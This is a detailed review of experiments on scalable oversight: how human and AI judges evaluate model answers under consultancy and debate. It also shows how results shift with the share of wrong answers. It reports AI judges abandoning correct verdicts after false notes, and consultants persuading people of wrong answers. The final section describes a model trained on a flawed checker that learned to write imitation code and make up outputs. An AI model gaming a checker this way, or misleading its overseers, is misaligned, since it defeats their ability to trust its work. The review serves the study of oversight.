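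The arguments worsened another measure, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and the score was 0.329 without the arguments and 0.376 with them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this result to the chat-only group's greater confidence in GPT-3.5, which was right on three quarters of the questions, and caution that the difference might not appear elsewhere. Like accuracy, the Brier score depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the same confidence would have given the chat-only group a much worse score if most of the answers had been wrong.

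### How people got the right answer from a wrong model

The researchers read all 72 conversations in which people succeeded even though GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the correct answer during the chat and did not clearly contradict itself afterwards, so those participants could have succeeded by believing it. Chang and colleagues encountered the same problem in *ChatBench*.

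Another 12 successes involved no useful questioning either. Four participants seem to have chosen the opposite of what they meant, one consulted an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing helpful from the chat. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from facts it gave them, or both. So people recognisably oversaw the model in about 21% of the cases where it was wrong, a little over half of the measured W.

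R may be inaccurate for the same reason. A participant who gave up a right answer for GPT-3.5's wrong one would lower R without having rejected any good advice.

Recchia and colleagues expect the search for contradictions to fail against a model that deceives competently or consistently holds a mistaken belief. For such a model, reweighting with a W of 37.5% would give too optimistic a result.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

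For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced the chat with a fixed written answer from GPT-4, so the model could no longer change sides. They also gave people much more opportunity to check the answer. They hired 106 British freelancers who had completed a small trial version, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4 had got 12 of the questions wrong, three in each subject.

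For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's reasoning and answer, and revised their estimates. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and revised their estimates again. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. In one Lojban item, for example, participants had to judge which of two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better. The translations differed in a single word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each.

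Ten other people did the same task with web search and no AI answer.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and web search | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search only (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |

Participants spent 20 minutes searching per question, or roughly 16 hours each, and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The experiment was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an eight-point benefit from the research questions, so a big benefit is unlikely.

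If every participant had an independent 74% chance of being right on each of the 48 questions, the standard deviation of their scores would be about six points. The scores of people who saw only GPT-4's answer varied less than that, as one would expect if they mostly followed GPT-4's answers. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had GPT-4's answer, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have pulled both strong and weak participants towards GPT-4's own score. But the group without AI was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

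An average of 74% allows many combinations of R and W. If R was 95%, W was 11%, and people caught about one of GPT-4's 12 errors. If R was 85%, W was 41%, and they caught about five. The research questions made no significant difference to accuracy on the wrong cases. The more than a thousand judgements of GPT-4's errors all concerned the same 12 mistakes, so they are much better evidence about these participants than about other errors a model might make.

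### More confident in wrong answers

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities given to one answer and the other. On this scale 50% is 0, 75% is 1.1 and 90% is 2.2.

In the group without research questions, confidence in the correct answer rose by an average of 1.17 from the first estimate to the last. Confidence in GPT-4's answer rose by 0.72 more when it was right than when it was wrong. Since a quarter of the answers were wrong, these two figures imply that confidence in GPT-4's answer rose by about 1.98 when it was right and 1.26 when it was wrong. The same calculation for the group with research questions gives 1.75 and 1.25.

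| Someone who began at 50% would finish with this much confidence in GPT-4's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without research questions | 88% | 78% |
| With research questions | 85% | 78% |

So GPT-4's research questions seem to have made people less sure of its correct answers and no less sure of its mistakes.

Research raised people's confidence in the correct answer on average, but the size of the gain depends heavily on s, the share of wrong answers. The gain equals 1.98(1 − s) − 1.26s, because confidence in a wrong answer counts against the person. With 10% wrong answers it would have been 1.66, and with 50% it would have been 0.36. Above 61%, the same behaviour would have left people less confident in the correct answer, on average, than when they started.

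### Was it confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues think people formed such a belief when they read GPT-4's answer, then became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one will find plenty of support. Several participants wrote that they settled on the AI's answer because they found nothing that contradicted it.

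That reasoning isn't foolish in itself. Suppose a person starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the search finds nothing, the person should become 80% sure, and this will happen with 70% of the wrong answers. But when the search finds a contradiction, confidence should drop to 33%, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 66%.

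In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. People may have overestimated how much they could conclude from a fruitless search, perhaps because of confirmation bias or because they misjudged how hard the subject was. Some may also have begun too cautiously and moved towards what they had read about the model in the instructions. People can also defer to the model without reading the evidence in a biased way. One participant who couldn't follow a legal question chose the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

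Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions about its 12 wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. The figure was 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority and 22% for all the Lojban questions. The poor quality of the questions helps explain why the guidance failed to help the group that received it. It can't explain why people grew more confident in wrong answers, because those without guidance did too.

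Lack of effort doesn't explain it well either. The 67 participants in the first wave received a flat fee for each question. The 39 in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer and could search for longer, although few did. People with the research questions did slightly worse than people without them in the first wave (72% against 74%), and this gap disappeared in the second. But confidence in the wrong answers rose in both waves.

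The difficulty of the subjects is a more serious rival explanation. If misleading web pages make the wrong answer look right, people will come to believe it whether or not an AI has suggested it first. The ten people who worked without AI could help distinguish the two explanations. If they drifted towards the same 12 wrong answers, the evidence was misleading, and if they didn't, GPT-4's answer probably caused the drift. A larger experiment could show half the participants the model's answer before their research and the other half only afterwards.

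Confirmation bias is therefore a plausible cause of the result, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. In the March 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues limit their negative findings to the simple protocols they tested, and say the findings reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They also say the bias may be weaker under stronger protocols or with expert judges. The second experiment does show that, even with extra time and access to sources, its participants didn't discover most of the model's errors or, on average, even doubt them.

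### When the judge can guess the model's answer

This leads Recchia and colleagues to a wider worry, which they call implicit consultancy. A judge who knows or thinks they can guess what the model has claimed may already lean towards that answer before oversight begins. Their example is a person who must decide whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. The model is usually right about other things, and the person's employer may be hoping for good news.

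The concern also applies to debate. Ideally, a debate judge starts out neutral and doesn't know which side the model favours. If the judge recognises the model's own answer, the debate becomes partly a consultation. The judge will probably accept that answer more often, which raises R and lowers W. The single accuracy figure from an assigned debate can hide this change because it combines debates in which the model's preferred answer was right with debates in which it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing for the effect by showing judges the model's default answer first and then running the protocol as usual.

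Outside the lab, people often see that answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. They cite a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which AI explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

AI judges can also be swayed by a prior verdict, even when they have the means to check it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether another AI had completed a task. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without any hint, then told it that an expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. A judge reversed up to 40% of its correct verdicts after such a false claim, and about one in ten after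 even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work.

In most of these reversals by the two Claude models (67% and 75%), the judge gathered the evidence, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. These two judges also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations, although harder tasks may have caused both the longer investigations and the changes. The two open-weight judges changed their verdicts less often after longer investigations.

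Two details make the comparison with Recchia's participants less direct. A note had the most influence when Brown and colleagues attributed it to a human expert and the least when they attributed it to an earlier AI judge. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note that the work had failed also did more damage than a false note that it had succeeded. Implicit consultancy concerns the second kind of error, in which the judge approves bad work because the model is supposed to be good.

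The 40% figure also covers only false notes, because Brown and colleagues counted only correct verdicts that a note overturned. Notes that are usually right would also correct some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 80 tasks out of 100 without a note, and changes its verdict in 40% of the cases where a note contradicts it. If 10% of the notes are wrong, they overturn about three correct verdicts and fix about seven wrong ones. If half are wrong, they overturn 16 and fix four. Under these assumptions, the notes help as long as they are wrong less often than the judge is without them. The simple remedies that Brown and colleagues tried prevented some of the harmful reversals but also some of the useful corrections.

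## Judges who start out wrong: Rahman and colleagues, 2025, and Carro and colleagues, 2026

An AI adviser can turn a judge's answer from right to wrong only if the judge started with the right answer. The damage it does therefore depends on the share of judges who start with the wrong answer, called b here. Two studies recorded people's answers before and after a debate or consultancy, so their results can be recomputed for other values of b.

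When a question has two possible answers, a consultancy can begin in four ways. If the adviser and the judge are both right, the judge only has to keep the same answer. If the adviser is right and the judge is wrong, the advice can help. If both are wrong, the judge will probably stay wrong, but the adviser hasn't talked the judge out of a correct answer. A wrong adviser does the most harm when the judge starts out right, because the judge may then switch to the wrong answer.

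Research on how people use AI advice has its own terms for these cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice. When the advice matches the first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance more broadly, as accepting any wrong advice, which is the same as false acceptance.

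### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each person judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the consultant and the debaters, and could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, as in the New York University experiment.

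Judges' general views on COVID-19 were a poor predictor of who would start out wrong. Before any advice, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

Over 448 debates, accuracy rose by 6.9 points, from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell by 1.3 points, from 61.4% to 60.0% (the figures are rounded). Splitting the consultancies by whether the judge was right at the start explains the fall.

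| Consultant | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Right at the end | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% | −14 |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% | +62 |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% | −71 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% | +17 |

Consultants who were wrong talked judges out of 71 correct answers, more than the 62 mistakes that consultants corrected when they were right. Under the narrow definition, judges over-relied in 51% of the cases where they could have, and under the broad one, in 63% of all cases with a wrong consultant.

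When a consultant disagreed with them, judges adopted the consultant's answer in 133 of 223 cases, or 60%. Persuasion was therefore more common than resistance, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance. Judges also had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they switched 75% of the time when they were wrong and the consultant was right, but 51% of the time when they were right and the consultant was wrong.

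Mainstream judges lost the most correct answers, going from correct to incorrect in 22.9% of all consultancies and 8.6% of all debates. Counting only sessions where they started out right, they ended up wrong in 36% of consultancies and 13% of debates. In 46 of the 52 consultancies where they went from right to wrong, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

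### Debate protects right answers

Adding up the rows gives R = 84% and W = 37% for consultancy. Debate, at 70%, overtakes consultancy when the consultant is wrong about 30% of the time. Always deferring to the consultant also scores 70% at that point, so consultancy is never clearly the best of the three.

R and W are averages over judges who started right and judges who started wrong. With these judges, W would be 49% if everyone started right and 19% if everyone started wrong. Two studies with identical AI errors could therefore report very different values of W because one recruited better-informed people.

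Rahman and colleagues report enough about changed answers to work out the corresponding rates for debate. Judges kept 85% of their correct first answers in debate and 69% in consultancy. They corrected wrong first answers at nearly the same rate, 45% in debate and 46% in consultancy, so debate's whole advantage came from judges keeping answers that were already right.

Whether a protocol raises accuracy then depends on b. At these rates, debate raises accuracy if more than 25% of judges start out wrong, and consultancy raises it only if more than 40% do. In the experiment, 37% started out wrong in debate and 39% in consultancy, both between the two thresholds. Both protocols would have lowered accuracy if 20% had started out wrong, and raised it if 50% had.

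The two mixes can also change together.

| Judges who start wrong (b) | Consultancy, 10% wrong advice | Consultancy, 50% wrong advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 67% | 81% |
| 50% | 77% | 58% | 65% |
| 90% | 71% | 49% | 49% |

When only 10% of the advice is wrong, consultancy beats debate in every row, but a judge who always followed the advice would score 90%. When half the advice is wrong, debate's lead shrinks from 14 points to zero as more judges start out wrong, because fewer of them begin with a right answer that debate can help them keep.

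The table treats a judge's mistakes as unrelated to the consultant's, as they are under random assignment. But real models may share people's misconceptions. Suppose that 40% of judges start out wrong and 10% of the advice is wrong. If the errors are unrelated, W is 37%. If the consultant is wrong only where the judge also starts out wrong, W drops to 19%, while overall accuracy falls only from 79% to 78%.

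It also treats the rates as fixed, although a better-informed group would probably abandon right answers less often. Among people who started out right, 41% of those with low initial confidence ended up wrong after consultancy, compared with 27% of those with high confidence.

Some of debate's advantage may also come from its judges being better and more practised. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already done the consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Starting accuracy was similar in the two conditions, but it doesn't measure how well someone evaluates an argument.

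On the other hand, experiments that assign an AI a wrong answer to defend may understate the harm from an AI that reaches a wrong answer on its own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that models persuaded an AI judge more often when arguing for positions they already held. The questions had no correct answers, and many were moral dilemmas, so the result may not apply to factual mistakes.

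The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

### Beliefs about new technology

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar and less political subjects, such as nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. They first asked people about the general topic, for instance whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People then chose between two specific statements. In the supersonic case, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and the other was that it merely funded research and gave up. After a debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, people chose again. Each person judged only one case.

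The five human experiments had 507 participants, and about half held the wrong general belief by design. When one group was too large, the researchers removed some of its responses at random. The main debate condition had 92 participants and consultancy had 80. The rest judged debates followed by a different question or by group discussion.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within chance, while people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

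People's general beliefs matched their answers to the specific question only about 67% of the time, so it is more informative to sort people by their first answer to that question. The counts of people who changed their minds make this possible.

| | Kept a right first answer | Corrected a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 69% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% | 45% |
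| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% (23 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 89% (34 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |

The pattern is the same with different people, topics and AI models. Carro and colleagues emphasise that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed (19 against 4). Consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Debate misled fewer people. They kept right answers more often than with consultancy, by 33 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

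### Unequal starts and second guesses

The debate group started out ten points less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The gap was partly because 60% of the consultancy group held the correct general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group. But even among people with the wrong general belief, only 20% of the debate group chose the right specific statement at first, compared with 37.5% of the consultancy group.

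Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the debate group and fell by 2.5 in the consultancy group, which gives debate an advantage of 19 points. This comparison overstates the advantage because the debate group started with more wrong answers to correct. If the consultancy group had started with as many wrong answers and changed its mind at the rates it actually did, its accuracy would have risen by six points, and debate's advantage would be ten points. If both groups had started with the consultancy group's mix of right and wrong answers, the advantage would be 14 points. Comparing only the final scores gives debate a lead of nine points, which is too small because the debate group started with lower accuracy.

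Some of the improvement might have happened without any debate. A first answer is partly luck, especially on an unfamiliar subject. If people who had guessed wrong guessed again, half of them would be right the second time. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that it occurs whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, people can easily mistake it for the effect of a programme if there is no equivalent comparison group.

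The debate group's initial accuracy of 41.3% was low for these questions, since the average before any advice was 48.5% across all the human experiments. If every first answer had been a guess, a return to that average would account for about seven of the 16 points gained. But people who guess again also abandon half of their right answers, and after debate the judges abandoned only 4 of 38, so regression to the average probably explains less than seven points of the gain.

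Unequal room to improve is a bigger problem for comparisons between groups of judges. Judges with the wrong general belief gained 24 points from debate, while those with the right one gained nine. Carro and colleagues caution that the first group may have gained more because it had more room to improve, and neither gain is statistically significant by itself.

The COVID-19 data give a rough idea of how often people switch answers without being persuaded to. When the consultant supported the judge's first answer, 10% of judges who were right still switched to the wrong answer, and 19% of those who were wrong switched to the right one. Some may have reacted against a weak argument, while others may just have reconsidered. A group that answered twice with no advice in between would provide a better measure, but neither study had one.

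### Claude Sonnet 4 as judge

An AI judge that knows the subject rarely starts out wrong, so Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief in its instructions. Half the judges received the right belief and half the wrong one. The instructions also told the judge to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

When judges started with the right belief, their accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after debate but fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. When they started with the wrong belief, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate and rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong starting beliefs, so these opposite changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

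| Judges given the wrong belief | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% → 84.9% | 83.9% → 69.6% |
| 50% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| 90% | 21.0% → 16.6% | 19.1% → 26.4% |

Debate leads by 15 points when 10% of judges start with the wrong belief and trails by 10 points when 90% do. The two protocols perform equally well when about 59% of judges start out wrong.

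Consultancy's success with misinformed judges could come from deference rather than from recognising the truth. Always deferring to a consultant who is wrong half the time gives a score of 50%, so deferring some of the time moves a judge's score towards 50%, even if that score started out lower. Under a simple model in which the judge either adopts the consultant's answer or keeps its own, Claude deferred about 40% of the time when its own belief was right and 26% when it was wrong. If the consultant were wrong only 10% of the time, the same deference rates would give an average score of 61% when half the judges are misinformed, ten points above debate.

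The changes after debate in this one comparison are small enough to be due to chance. However, Carro and colleagues found changes in the same directions in all seven of their experiments with panels of AI judges, where each judge read the debate before any discussion. Debate seems to have pushed most of these judges further towards the belief their instructions gave them. This resembles the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues suspected in people, but the judges could also have been following their instructions.

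The results differed for other models. Among judges given the wrong belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. If 90% of judges were given the wrong belief, debate would raise Gemini's overall accuracy by 15 percentage points and lower GPT-5.2's by nine.

Carro and colleagues also ran Claude without telling it what to believe, and those results can be used to check the reweighting. Claude's score started at about 85% in both protocols. To match that, about 8% of the instructed judges in debate and 9% in consultancy would need to start with the wrong belief. With those shares, reweighting predicts scores of 87% after debate and 70% after consultancy. The actual scores were 79% and 77%, so debate led by two points instead of the predicted 17. In debate, Claude was much more likely to give up a right answer when its instructions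 didn't tell it what to believe.

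## Judging a stronger model's own answers to code and logic problems: Elasky and colleagues, 2026

Carro and colleagues had their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues instead let the AI solve each problem itself, so every wrong answer was a real mistake. The judge then had to decide whether the AI's single answer was correct.

### An answer, a critic and a verdict

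One AI, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. In debate, a second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and decides for itself whether to agree. Each gives two speeches, and then a weaker model, the judge, labels the answer correct or incorrect. Debate is compared with open consultancy, which has no critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both setups, so a critic can't help just by quoting text the judge hasn't read.

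The problems were 976 programming tasks, in which a program had to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
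| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 40% |

The last column follows from the debaters' solo scores, and the proposers' accuracy in the debates matches it.

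A study that uses natural errors depends on its answer key to identify them correctly. In an earlier experiment on another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to the tests, which sometimes failed programs that did what the task asked. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks in that set, found at least one flaw in 57% of them, and left the set out of the main study.

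### Debate caught more errors without rejecting more right answers

Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 score for "incorrect" is the harmonic mean of precision (the percentage of answers labelled incorrect that are incorrect) and recall (the percentage of incorrect answers that get that label). The F1 score for "correct" is calculated the same way.

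Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points with the larger Qwen pairing, 14.0 with Gemini and 15.7 with Claude. It made no clear difference with gpt-oss (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pairing (−0.2).

In the three pairings that gained, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false rejections by less than two. These are percentages of all answers, right and wrong. Dividing the drop in false acceptances by the share of wrong answers gives the drop in how often judges accepted a wrong answer, which is much larger.

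| Debaters | R, consultancy → debate | W, consultancy → debate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95% → 95% | 39% → 67% | 80.5% → 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% → 100% | 51% → 78% | 80.8% → 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% → 99% | 30% → 53% | 69.7% → 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 93% → 95% | 58% → 58% | 81.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84% → 88% | 62% → 57% | 76.4% → 77.6% |

The last row is rougher than the others because the consultancy run included extra problems. The puzzle results are also based on few errors, because the improvement in W comes from 12 of 45 wrong answers for Gemini and 11 of 47 for Claude.

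All five judges beat the deference baseline in both protocols, which few judges in the earlier experiments did. In the top three rows, debate did at least as well as consultancy on right answers and much better on wrong ones. Those rows therefore have no crossover share, and debate stays ahead however often the proposer errs, as long as R and W stay the same.

Debate led consultancy partly because hearing only the proposer's defence made Claude Opus 4.5 worse at catching errors. When it judged from the answer alone, it caught 60% of errors but accepted just 65% of right answers. After hearing the proposer's defence, it accepted 96% of right answers but caught only 30% of errors. In debate it caught 53%, still slightly less than from the answer alone. In the larger Qwen pairing, by contrast, the judge caught 36% of errors from the answer alone, 39% in consultancy and 67% in debate, so there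 the critic exposed errors that the judge would otherwise have missed.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The larger Qwen critic rejected 73% of the wrong answers, twice as many as its judge did alone. The Claude critic rejected only 49%, fewer than its judge, but it was still the better classifier because it rejected 3% of the right answers, compared with the judge's 35%. The gpt-oss critic rejected 47% of the wrong answers and its judge 60%, so the critic could do little to help the judge.

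One programming task asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and subtree sizes that add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least five. The judge worked through that case, saw that the program would accept a total of three, and rejected the program.

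A gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler objection. The critic correctly said that the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge then wrote a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%, while the rates for the three judges that gained from debate stayed between 88% and 100% in both formats. No human checked Opus's labels, but a few doubtful labels could not explain the 51-point drop for gpt-oss.

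This explanation of the five results is reasonable but may not be the only one. The two pairings that didn't meet one condition didn't meet the other either, so the experiment can't show whether debate needs both. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable. The two null results don't rule out gains of three to five points.

Elasky and Nakasako had reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong. That can still happen here, because the critics endorsed 27% of the proposer's errors with the larger Qwen model, 22% with Gemini and 51% with Claude. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that the same three pairings also improved on mathematics.

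The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same. Two of the deleted instructions told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt and to reject a program only after finding an input on which it fails. In debate, a critic can supply such an input, but in consultancy the judge must find one unaided, so the original prompt may have favoured debate. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

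### The gain at other error rates

If R doesn't change, the gain in accuracy from debate is s times the gain in W. R did rise slightly, by one puzzle for Gemini and two for Claude, and the table includes those changes.

| Share of wrong answers | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.5 points | +2.6 | +3.8 |
| 10% | +2.9 | +3.9 | +4.8 |
| 30% | +8.4 | +8.9 | +9.0 |
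| 50% | +13.9 | +14.0 | +13.1 |

When 30% of the answers are wrong, the three gains are nearly equal. At 5%, most of Claude's gain comes from the two extra right answers that the judge accepted. Catching more errors adds only 1.2 to 1.4 points in each pairing. Under the simpler prompt, the Qwen gains would probably be about half as large.

Debate can consistently beat consultancy and still do worse than deference, which means accepting every answer. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate beats deference only if more than about 6% of the answers are wrong. If 5% were wrong, debate would score 94.0% and deference 95%.

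These forecasts keep W fixed. TheProposer and critic are copies of the same model, so if a better model's remaining errors were mainly ones it also missed as a critic, debate would gain less than forecast.

### Macro-F1 still depends on the mix

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 to avoid favouring judges who default to one verdict. To see how far it succeeds, let e be the share of all answers that the judge mislabels, which is (1 − s)(1 − R) + s(1 − W). Then

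F1 for "correct" = 2(1 − s)R / [2(1 − s)R + e]

F1 for "incorrect" = 2sW / [2sW + e]

and macro-F1 is their average. Both formulas contain s. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so that R = 90% and W = 60%.

| Share of wrong answers | This judge's accuracy | This judge's macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of a judge who always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.74 | 0.33 |
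| 30% | 81% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 87% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 88.5% | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Macro-F1 partly does what Elasky and colleagues wanted, because a judge who accepts everything can never score above 0.5, however rare errors become. But the careful judge's score falls from 0.74 to 0.64 as errors become rarer, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

The fall comes from precision. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) points out that precision depends on how common correct outputs are. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, this judge rejects 300 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 86% of its rejections are correct. If only 100 are wrong, it rejects 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 40% of its rejections are correct. The simple average of R and W is 75% in both cases.

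The ranking of two protocols can still depend on the share of wrong answers under macro-F1. In the invented example near the start, protocol A had R = 95% and W = 20%, protocol B had R = 85% and W = 60%, and their accuracies crossed at 20% wrong answers. Their macro-F1 scores cross at about 3%, so protocol B, which catches more errors, scores higher over a much wider range of wrong-answer shares than it does under accuracy. But that wider range reflects how macro-F1 weights the two kinds of mistake.

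A gain can also look bigger in macro-F1 than in accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. For the larger Qwen pairing, the 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to 7.4 points of accuracy. If 5% of the answers were wrong and R and W stayed the same, debate would still gain about 10 points of macro-F1 but only 1.5 points of accuracy.

### What each kind of mistake costs in training

A small gain in accuracy could still matter if the judge's verdicts are used to train the proposer. Elasky and colleagues think false acceptances do more damage in such training than false rejections, and experiments with automatic checkers, such as test suites for programs, give this view some support.

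Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model on Python problems and corrupted the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 13% of new problems before training and 20.8% after training with a perfect checker. It solved 16.0% after training with a checker that rejected 70% of right answers and all wrong ones, and 14.6% after training with a checker that accepted all right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Both checkers had the same 30-point margin between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted (R + W − 100), but the model improved almost twice as much with the one that rejected right answers.

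Even this result may depend on the mix. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, learning speed is proportional to

(R + W − 1) / √[a(1 − a)],

where a is the share of answers that the checker accepts and all the quantities are fractions. When 87% of answers are wrong, roughly the starting point here, the harsh checker accepts 4% and the lenient one 74%, and the formula makes learning 2.3 times as fast with the harsh one. When 10% are wrong, they accept 27% and 97%, and learning is 2.6 times as fast with the lenient one. The two are equal at 50%. So if mistakes are random, false acceptance isn't always the more costly kind, and for a proposer that is usually right it may be the cheaper one. All the training runs began with the same weak model, so they don't test this reversal.

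The stronger argument concerns systematic mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic using a checker with one deliberate flaw. When the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code and make up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. This can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because training makes the rewarded mistake more common.

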